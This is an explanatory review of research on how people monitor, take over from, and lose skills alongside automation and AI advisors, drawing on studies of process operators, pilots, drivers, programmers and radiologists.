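Operators who adjust their checking to a machine's reliability can still check too little, because they learn how often it fails mostly from the failures they notice. An operator who catches a third of the failures and never hears about the rest will think the machine fails a third as often as it does, and will check less than their own standards require. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi and colleagues found that people's trust rose when they had missed the failures, as if the machine had worked correctly, and fell when they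 had caught them.

Operators may also check too little because looking at the second screen takes up their own time, while a burst tank harms many other people. The amount of checking that makes sense for an operator, given everything else the shift manager wants done, could be far too little to keep the plant safe. If so, calling operators complacent and telling them to be careful doesn't address the cause.

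Much of this dispute matters little to an engineer who wants to count the operator as a safety barrier, because the catch rate is equally low whether the operator was careless or was sensibly doing something else. The dispute matters more for deciding what to change and whether to blame the operator.

### Do experts do better?

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it failed to flag, because one relies on it. They wrote that this bias also affects experts, that it can occur in teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They see the two as overlapping problems in which attention plays a central role.

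"Cannot be prevented" is stronger than studies can support. They can show that the kinds of training tried by 2010 did not eliminate the problem, but not that no training ever could, and a measure that fails to eliminate errors may still reduce them. The finding about experts is more useful because it answers the easiest objection to the laboratory work, that professionals would not make the same mistakes.

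Researchers now apply these results to AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites the 2010 review on experts and training, and distinguishes reviewers who defer to a machine from those whose competence has declined. The complacency experiments support this distinction, since their participants missed faults that they had been able to detect by hand shortly before.

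People also differ in how well they monitor automation. *Lessons Lost* (2021), from the American research organisation MITRE, describes a questionnaire that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed in the early 1990s to measure a person's potential for complacency. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation version of the 2007 research, reports that people who said they trusted automation more, had more confidence in it and used it more often monitored worse overall. About a third of the participants in *Near-Perfect Automation* did catch the overlooked target, so some operators at a plant might be much better at this than others. It would be hard to tell which, because each operator may face a real failure only once in several years.

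### What can an hour in a laboratory show?

Laboratory experiments mostly test students and other volunteers in sessions of about an hour. They can show that people begin to miss a machine's failures within minutes, even without years of habit or a night shift. Because the experimenters decide when the machine fails, they know exactly how many failures people missed, while the people running a plant usually learn only about the missed failures that caused trouble.

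These experiments are much worse at predicting the share of failures a working operator would catch. Volunteers have little at stake and don't know the process, while experienced operators may recognise when their machine tends to fail, which suggests that real operators would do better. But volunteers also know they are in an experiment and may expect something to go wrong. A reactor operator has no particular reason to expect a failure on a given day, and has had months rather than minutes to get used to the machine. Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring declined with experience, which suggests that this longer exposure would make operators worse, but three sessions are too few to show where the decline stops.

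Very reliable machines are also hard to study in a short session. Two errors in 40 minutes is a rate of three an hour, while *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours. When each participant faces only one failure of a given kind, the experimenters learn only whether that person caught it. With 73 participants, the 34% catch rate could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction by chance. The results suggest that a person watching a nearly perfect machine may well miss its one silent error, but they don't give engineers a number to use in a safety calculation.

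## Can someone who has only been watching take over in time?

An operator who notices that something is wrong still has to work out what it is and act in time. Suppose the reactor receives 5 kg of the second ingredient a minute and, once the stirrer's coupling slips, 4 kg of that collects in the tank without reacting. If the cooling jacket can cool at most 80 kg reacting at once, the operator has 20 minutes from the first slip. An operator who notices after 12 minutes and needs 1 minute to stop the feed has 4 minutes to spare if understanding the problem takes 3 minutes, but is 3 minutes too late if it takes 10.

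Psychologists call it the out-of-the-loop problem when people who were watching a process take over more slowly or less well than people who were controlling it. A takeover is an override in which the operator takes direct control of a running process. In this example, whether the takeover comes in time depends on the operator's understanding of the process.

### Why watching gives a poorer picture

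The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. The reactor operator could read both the half-degree dip and the low motor current correctly and still not get past the first level. Researchers often measure awareness by pausing a simulator without warning, blanking the screens and asking what was on them, what it meant and what was about to happen.

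Endsley lists several ways automation can reduce this awareness. Operators may be slower to detect a failure and to understand the state of the system, and they may not understand well how a complicated machine works. Automation also changes the displays and the amount of work.

Someone who controls the reactor by hand constantly makes small predictions. They open the cooling valve a little and expect the temperature to fall by half a degree in three minutes. If it doesn't, they know something has changed. An operator who watches a controller move the same valve can see the same numbers, but has made no prediction to compare them with. People also tend to remember what they came up with themselves better than what they were given, which psychologists call the generation effect.

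Mitchell and colleagues apply this to people who supervise AI agents, which can produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them. They describe experienced software developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time, but developers who rely on them know much less about what the agent did than about what it was supposed to do.

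### Experiments on controlling and watching

Around 1980, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel compared participants who used a joystick to make a cursor follow a moving target with participants who watched an autopilot do it. Occasionally, the cursor abruptly began to respond differently to the controls, and participants had to signal when they noticed.

People who were steering detected faults better than those who were only watching when speed and accuracy were considered together, probably because they could feel the change through the joystick. The opposite result was also plausible, since people who are only watching have less to do, and people who are steering may correct for a fault without realising it and so hide it from themselves. Kessel and Wickens also found that people who had first learned to steer were better at detecting faults when they later watched. This supports Bainbridge's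 concern about operators who never ran the process by hand, although a few hours with a joystick is very different from a career in a control room.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied decisions instead of steering. Participants solved navigation problems with an expert system. At the lowest level of automation, they decided alone. At successively higher levels, the system recommended a choice, acted if the participant agreed, acted unless the participant objected, or did everything itself. The system then failed, and participants had to decide without it.

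Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and their awareness depended on how much control they had kept. Fully automating decisions reduced people's understanding of the situation much more than their perception of the facts. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. If so, telling operators to watch the screen would not help much, because these participants had apparently seen the information they needed.

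*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar advantage for people who made the final decision. In a flight simulation, a computer found and identified a target, and then either the pilot or the computer decided when to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they made that decision themselves.

Endsley and Kaber got different results in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which tested a wider range of intermediate levels on a dynamic control task. Higher levels of automation tended to go with better awareness, and had almost no consistent relationship with performance after a failure. Automation can give people time to look around and think, but whether they use it to follow the process probably depends on what else they have to do.

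### The trade-off across 18 experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided tasks into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a machine as more automated if it did more of a step or also took on later steps.

Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means that a quantity always rose with the degree of automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that it had no consistent direction.

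| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally improved performance while the automation worked and worsened it after a breakdown. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. But of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, only five found that it got worse with more automation. Three found essentially no relationship, and one found an improvement.

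The correlations measure how consistent the direction of the effect was, not its size, so −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by 34%. An experiment in which participants took one second longer to recover could count as much as one in which they crashed. An engineer cannot use these figures to calculate how much extra time an operator needs.

The trade-off seemed strongest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that spanned this change, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues therefore advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever their ability to take over might matter. They found no level of automation low enough to improve routine performance without harming performance after a breakdown.

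The −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments that crossed the threshold measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers, including Onnasch, ran both. The idea that choosing an action keeps people's understanding up to date is plausible and fits Endsley and Kiris's result, but two experiments are not enough to establish a threshold.

### Recommending an action or displaying information

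The reactor's machine-learning advisor recommends a feed rate, and the operator has to click "accept". If the 2014 analysis is right, the damage to the operator's understanding starts here, even though the machine waits for approval, because the machine produces the answer and leaves the person to approve it. Baum and Laux draw their boundary later, between a machine that waits for approval and one that acts unless somebody stops it.

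A different advisor could use the same records to estimate how much unreacted ingredient is in the tank, show how that estimate has changed over the past hour, and leave the feed rate to the operator. The operator would then have to think about the state of the tank every few minutes to choose a rate. If the advisor went down, they would know roughly what was in the tank and would have just made a similar decision. However, they would have more work, and on ordinary days they would choose worse rates if an advisor that chose them would do better.

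This argument is about losing the machine's help. A machine that stays on and gives wrong information is a different problem, and a display can mislead people too. If the estimate were 10 kg when the tank held 60 kg, an operator who carefully chose a feed rate from it would choose a dangerous one.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested airline pilots in a simulator with two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One showed where the ice was, and the other gave instructions on what to do. Both helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid at all, and the drop was larger with the aid that gave instructions. So displaying information seems safer when an aid is wrong, but inaccurate information could still mislead pilots who chose their own actions.

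### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks after brief training. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the experiments used anyone else, and these gave little support for the trade-off. One, with military personnel, even found worse routine performance at higher degrees of automation. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance by hand after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect.

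Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported a test with eight licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed operating procedures in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing computer help. During a test of the pressure relief system, one valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to isolate it. The stuck valve caused trouble again during a later disturbance and when the reactor shut down automatically.

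More automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure. Their situation awareness scores went up, which is the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. The slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) report a partial eta-squared of 0.30 for the effect on awareness. This means the degree of automation accounted for 30% of the variation that remained after setting aside the other sources of variation in the design.

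The crews' opinions did fit the trade-off. With more automation, they reported more difficulties from being out of the loop (0.20 on the same scale) and worse cooperation with the machine (0.41).

The slides describe three other simulator studies. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on handling failures, awareness or workload. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. In another, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to help. The researchers found 17 moments when operators had probably lost track of the plant, but concluded after a closer look that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. This study did not vary the degree of automation, so it could not show whether less automation would have been better.

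The remaining study raised the more basic problem of how to rank tasks by automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six realistic scenarios, using records of how many automatic devices were active and for how long, but almost any ranking was possible depending on how they did the calculation. Several airlines had a similar problem. They started with policies that defined fixed levels of automation for pilots, then dropped them because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that can't be ranked from least to most automated.

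### Did the nuclear study test the right thing?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues made five objections. The most important is that a valve had stuck while the automation, a computer that helped with the procedures, was working as designed. They argued that a good aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and that the trade-off concerns what happens when the aid itself disappears or makes mistakes.

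They also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what they need to know to act. This objection seems right, because a rating given afterwards could reflect general expertise or what the crew had worked out by the end. It weakens the finding that awareness improved, but not the finding that crews handled the failure equally well.

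The other objections were that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the crews' own ratings. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios, which gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, and still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They also noted that the 2014 analysis had accepted indirect measures of awareness, such as errors that suggested a person had lost track.

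The extra data answer the complaint about too few crews fairly well, but the fault tested was still a stuck valve, not a failure of the aid. The nuclear study gives good reason not to assume that results from students apply to licensed crews, who have years of training and work with colleagues. It doesn't show that such crews would cope equally well if a highly automated aid stopped working or gave them wrong instructions.

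Skraaning and Jamieson took up this disagreement in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition covers only the unexplained loss of an automatic function. It leaves out cases where every part of the automation works as designed but a faulty sensor feeds it bad data, or where two automatic systems work against each other. The broad definition covers every unwelcome surprise, which makes it too vague to test. They proposed separate categories for simple breakdowns, failures that arise from the wider system, and designs that mislead their users.

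The slipping stirrer shows why the definition matters, because the advisor's recommendation is wrong even though its software and sensors are all working. In the usual experiment, the aid disappears and everyone knows it, while in the nuclear study, part of the plant broke but the aid kept working. Neither situation is quite like that of an operator who sees a plausible but wrong recommendation on the screen.

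### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeover times most thoroughly in cars. In partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Conditional automation lets the driver do something else until the car signals them to take over.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to take over. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning included a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they had been holding a phone or tablet, or doing another task that required looking away from the road.

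Takeover times vary much more when there is no urgency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and tended to take longer when they had been reading. Some of the slow drivers were probably just in no hurry, so these figures don't show how long they would have needed in an emergency.

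The fast times are also misleading because a driver can have both hands on the wheel before understanding the traffic. Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner, but their takeovers were worse. Merat and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A designer who allowed only the average reaction time of three seconds would leave out most of the recovery.

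Drivers also differ in how far out of the loop they are when the warning comes. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe some studies in which partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload and others in which their workload was much the same as in manual driving. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

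Most of these takeover times are measured from a warning, so they leave out the time a driver needs to notice a failure that the car has not detected. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) reviewed 164 studies of driving automation and found only two with the kind of failure that Skraaning and Jamieson attribute to the wider system. Drivers in experiments mostly face a narrow set of similar takeovers, and repetition is one factor that makes people faster at taking over.

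Process operators usually have more time than drivers, but they may also have more to work out. The manual operators Bainbridge described gave themselves 15 to 30 minutes to get a sense of the process before they took over. If the reactor's advisor announces that a new feed rate will take effect in sixty seconds, an operator who has been following the batch has plenty of time to cancel it. An operator who has just returned to the desk can cancel it just as quickly, but has only a minute to understand the state of the process, which took the manual operators at least 15 minutes.

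## Which skills fade without practice, and how fast?

An operator who notices the slipping stirrer and understands the problem in time still needs the skill to deal with it. Bainbridge assumed that this skill fades without use. Psychologists usually study this by teaching people a task and testing them again after a period without practice.

### What people forget when they stop altogether

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. People tested within a day of training had lost almost nothing. Those tested after more than a year without practice had lost up to 1.4 standard deviations, enough to put the average person below about 92% of the scores from the end of training.

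People lost more skill on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15 standard deviations on average), than on physical ones (0.75). They also lost more when researchers scored accuracy (1.00) rather than speed (0.32). At the reactor, working out how much unreacted ingredient is in the tank is a cognitive task that requires accuracy, so this skill might fade fairly quickly.

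The figures are a poor guide to exactly how quickly skills fade. Average losses were smaller after one to three months without practice (0.65) than after one to seven days (1.01), presumably because researchers used different tasks for different intervals. Half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and 88% came from laboratories. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covered only research relevant to workplaces, reports an average loss of only 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the time without practice.

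The largest analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports on skills that involve movement. On average, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after 13 months. In a dissertation on the same research, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), Tatel found that people retained accuracy better if they had occasional chances to practise, and better on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones. Tatel could not establish which real-world skills fade fastest.

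Tatel also suspects that these estimates are too low, because many researchers report an average over several attempts, and people relearn a skill during testing. Someone who misses the first golf putt by two feet and sinks the next nine will appear to have forgotten very little, but a reactor operator facing a runaway has only the first attempt.

### Pilots who have watched the autopilot for years

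Automation rarely keeps people away from a task completely. Airline pilots still follow the flight while the autopilot flies, and many airlines let them switch it off now and then. Experiments on complete disuse can't show whether this is enough practice to keep their skills.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots spent about five hours in a full simulator, flying with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine requests but had instructions not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

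The 16 pilots' hand flying was mostly intact. Only two said they ever practised without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer. With neither aid, the pilots strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions during the arrival, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the flight computer. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made no such errors.

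The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made some instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared that altimeter with the others, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 pilots slowed the aircraft until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. The pilots noticed faults much more easily than they identified them and kept them from affecting the flight.

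The pilots Casner and colleagues studied seem to have kept their fine control of the aircraft better than the thinking that goes with it, although Bainbridge expected fine control to fade first. An earlier experiment that Casner and colleagues set out to follow up, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), had found the same difference in pilots who stopped flying for four months. If it also holds in control rooms, an operator who takes over the reactor may handle the cooling valve quite well while misjudging what is in the tank. The problem would be more serious for people who work with machine-learning advisors, because these people's work is nearly all thinking.

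However, Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Unreliable airspeed is difficult for any crew, so some of the pilots might have handled it just as badly twenty years earlier. The evidence that skills faded is stronger for navigation, because all 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly with the radio equipment and none still practised with it.

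The researchers also asked pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their cognitive skills depends on whether they actively follow what the automation is doing or let their minds drift. This is plausible, but easily distracted pilots might navigate badly however much they had practised.

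### Is automation the cause?

Several studies have found that pilots with less recent practice are worse at flying by hand, as we would expect if automation erodes skill by taking away practice.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 captains of long-haul aircraft with 30 first officers on short-haul routes. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the past 30 days and the first officers 16.6. The airline chose nearly all of them at random, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. Near the end of a simulated flight, the autopilot failed and the pilots had to follow the radio beams to the runway by hand. Seven captains and two first officers went outside the limits allowed in a licence test.

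In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a similar approach. Whether pilots belonged to the long-haul or short-haul fleet best predicted how well they flew. Recent practice also predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) likewise found a link between pilots' manual handling and their recent flying. According to Haslbeck and colleagues' description of that work, flying in the few weeks before the test mattered more than total career hours.

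These correlations can't show that automation caused the difference. In the 2014 study, the captains were on average 20 years older than the first officers, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. The captains' last two training sessions had focused on decision-making, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. Selecting pilots at random made each group typical of its fleet, but it didn't remove these differences between the groups.

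Long-haul pilots also land less often because their flights are long. A pilot who crosses an ocean six times a month would get few landings even in an aircraft with no autopilot. The fleet comparisons are therefore better evidence that practice matters than that automation reduced it. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often.

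A 1995 simulator study by Veillette, summarised by Haslbeck and colleagues, bears more directly on automation. Pilots used to automated cockpits strayed further from the ideal flight path than pilots used to traditional ones. But these pilots had not been randomly assigned to their aircraft either.

Gan and Gan reviewed the evidence from aviation and colonoscopy in September 2026 and concluded that none of it isolates how a change in practice affects later performance without the machine. An airline could test this by randomly assigning some of its pilots to fly by hand on every tenth flight and others to leave the autopilot on, and testing everyone before and after a year. Even without such a trial, the retention experiments show that disuse causes people to lose skills, and the pilot studies show that professionals with less practice perform worse. Automation that removes most of someone's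 practice therefore probably does them some harm, but nobody can tell from these studies how much to expect after a given number of years.

Pilots may not be able to tell how much their own skills have faded. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) reports that 30 airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres without automation performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, these pilots had rated their skills higher than their flying justified. An overconfident operator might be willing to take over, but would then do it badly.

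### Accountants who lost their software

Office workers can also lose skills they stop practicing. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the system was taken out of use, the accountants found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system used no machine learning.

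The accountants' situation is closer than the pilots' to that of someone who works with an advisor, because accounting takes knowledge and judgement rather than manual skill. Unlike pilots, the accountants also had no simulator sessions or licence tests to keep them in practice. But the study had no comparable group that had kept doing the work by hand, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from automation and how much from changes in accounting rules or the business, which can be large over ten years.

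### Losing a skill and never having had it

After a decade with the same system, a department will usually employ some people who joined after the system arrived and never learned to do the work by hand. If managers switch the system off, these people may fail in the same way as colleagues whose skills have faded.

A fall in the average test score can mean that operators have lost skill or that newcomers never acquired it. For example, ten reactor operators might each score 80 out of 100 on a test of running a batch without the advisor. Every year one of them retires, and the replacement, who trained with the advisor from the start, scores 50. After five years the average has fallen to 65, although no operator has become worse. The plant would have to test the same operators repeatedly to detect deskilling, and compare newcomers trained with and without the advisor to find out whether it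 keeps them from learning.

The reassuring result about hand flying also depends on good initial training. Casner and colleagues warn that it may not apply to future pilots if flight schools cut back on manual flying. Their pilots had practised until the skill was nearly automatic, and a pilot who never reaches that point has less to retain.

### Learning to program with an AI assistant

Researchers can study learning in a single afternoon, while deskilling may take years. This is probably one reason the best-controlled experiments with AI are about learning.

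In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

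Programmers who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 27 percentage points. Programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of them spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

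The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is less certain than the overall result, but they have a good explanation for it. The typical programmer ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and fixing them taught people what the quiz later tested. Similarly, a trainee who lets the reactor get slightly too warm and has to bring the temperature back down learns something they would miss with a perfect controller.

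How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Twelve relied on it to write or fix their code, and their groups averaged between 24% and 39%. Another twelve asked it for explanations, with or without code, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Some groups also had only two or three members.

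### What a quiz after one task leaves unknown

The quiz came minutes after the task, so it can't show whether the gap would last. Programmers who worked without the assistant might have forgotten most of what they learned by the following month. Those who used it might have caught up the second or third time they needed Trio, especially if a real job had depended on it. People taking a quiz also know there is something to find, whereas a programmer reviewing an AI's code at work has to suspect an error first. None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so the trial provides no evidence that experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

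Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with AI agents, which write and run code with less human involvement than a chat assistant. That seems likely for people who never look at the code, but less clear for those who use the time they save to study it.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a later experiment with a longer delay, compares 29 students who had AI help on a programming task with 26 who did not. Those with help did better on the task, scoring 0.89 out of 1 against 0.69, but remembered less about their work immediately afterwards (0.41 against 0.53). Two days later the scores were almost unchanged, at 0.39 and 0.52. The students with AI help had therefore learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster. Part of the memory test asked students to recall a line of their own code, which is easier for those who wrote it themselves and is a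 poor measure of whether they could spot a mistake.

Unaided performance can also drop too soon for deskilling to explain it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an assistant that would give them the answer. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning, those who had been using it solved fewer problems than the others and gave up more readily. People don't forget fractions within one session, but those who had used the assistant may have missed the chance to warm up, or been less willing to work hard at something that had just been effortless. An operator whose advisor suddenly fails might have the same trouble, even with their skills intact.

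Other results are weaker or show the opposite. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people improved less at logic puzzles when AI help was cheap than when they had none, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such trials, describes a 211-participant trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

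Again, these people chose how to use the assistant, but the pattern resembles that of Shen and Tamkin's programmers. Trainees at the reactor would have less choice. Their advisor shows a feed rate and an "accept" button, and they can't ask it why the rate has gone up. If the shift leaves time, a trainee could still learn by writing down a rate before looking at the advisor's and then working out why the two differ.

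## Do people catch the mistakes of machine-learning advisors?

Most of the evidence on monitoring and takeover concerns autopilots, automatic fault detectors and other machines that control or watch over something. Advisors differ from these machines in ways that weaken some steps of Bainbridge's argument and strengthen others.

### How an advisor differs from an autopilot

Someone who works with an advisor keeps practicing the task to some extent, unless they accept its advice without thinking. A radiologist with an AI system still looks at every X-ray, while a pilot on autopilot may not touch the controls for hours. The radiologist also doesn't have to take control of an unstable process when the advisor is wrong, so Bainbridge's points about manual skill and hurried takeovers matter less.

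An advisor's errors are also harder to catch than an autopilot's disconnection, which usually sets off a warning. An advisor that gets a case wrong shows its answer in the same place and format as always, or leaves something out. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four language models 64 written radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. The models reported the second finding nearly every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of scenarios, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. A doctor reading a thorough report on the nodule would have no hint that anything was missing.

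One doctor also sees too few cases to notice that an advisor performs badly overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. It turned out to miss two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

Advisors also tend to make mistakes on cases that people find hard. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI was wrong and one person working without its advice had disagreed with it, a second person working without advice also disagreed only 47% of the time. The earlier example of 1,000 reactor batches assumed that the operator's mistakes were unrelated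 to the advisor's. If they overlap, the operator will sometimes make the same mistake independently and see no disagreement to investigate.

People who use an advisor for years may learn where it goes wrong, for instance that it recommends too much feed on cold mornings. An update can remove that weakness and introduce another, so what the operator learned becomes misleading. Bainbridge's doubts about whether people can check a machine therefore seem to apply more strongly to advisors than her worry about lost practice does.

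### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure how often people catch an advisor's mistakes only if they know when the advisor is wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. These experiments measure automation bias. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this bias from the slow change in what doctors practise once a tool has taken over part of their work.

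In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI system that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). In some scans, the system had marked a normal variation in the blood vessels.

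| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly with right advice | Mammograms rated correctly with wrong advice | Brain scans rated clear without AI | The same scans rated clear with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Wrong advice misled very experienced readers less in both experiments. However, each brain-scan percentage comes from only 30 readings, so a modest effect on the experts could have gone unnoticed. Dratsch and colleagues compared right advice with wrong advice, without a baseline of unaided readings, so the gaps in their figures combine the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones.

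Sánchez also points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than radiologists would see from a system in clinical use. This could bias the result in either direction. The low-prevalence experiments suggest that radiologists would catch fewer errors if errors were rarer, but they might also take more care with real patients.

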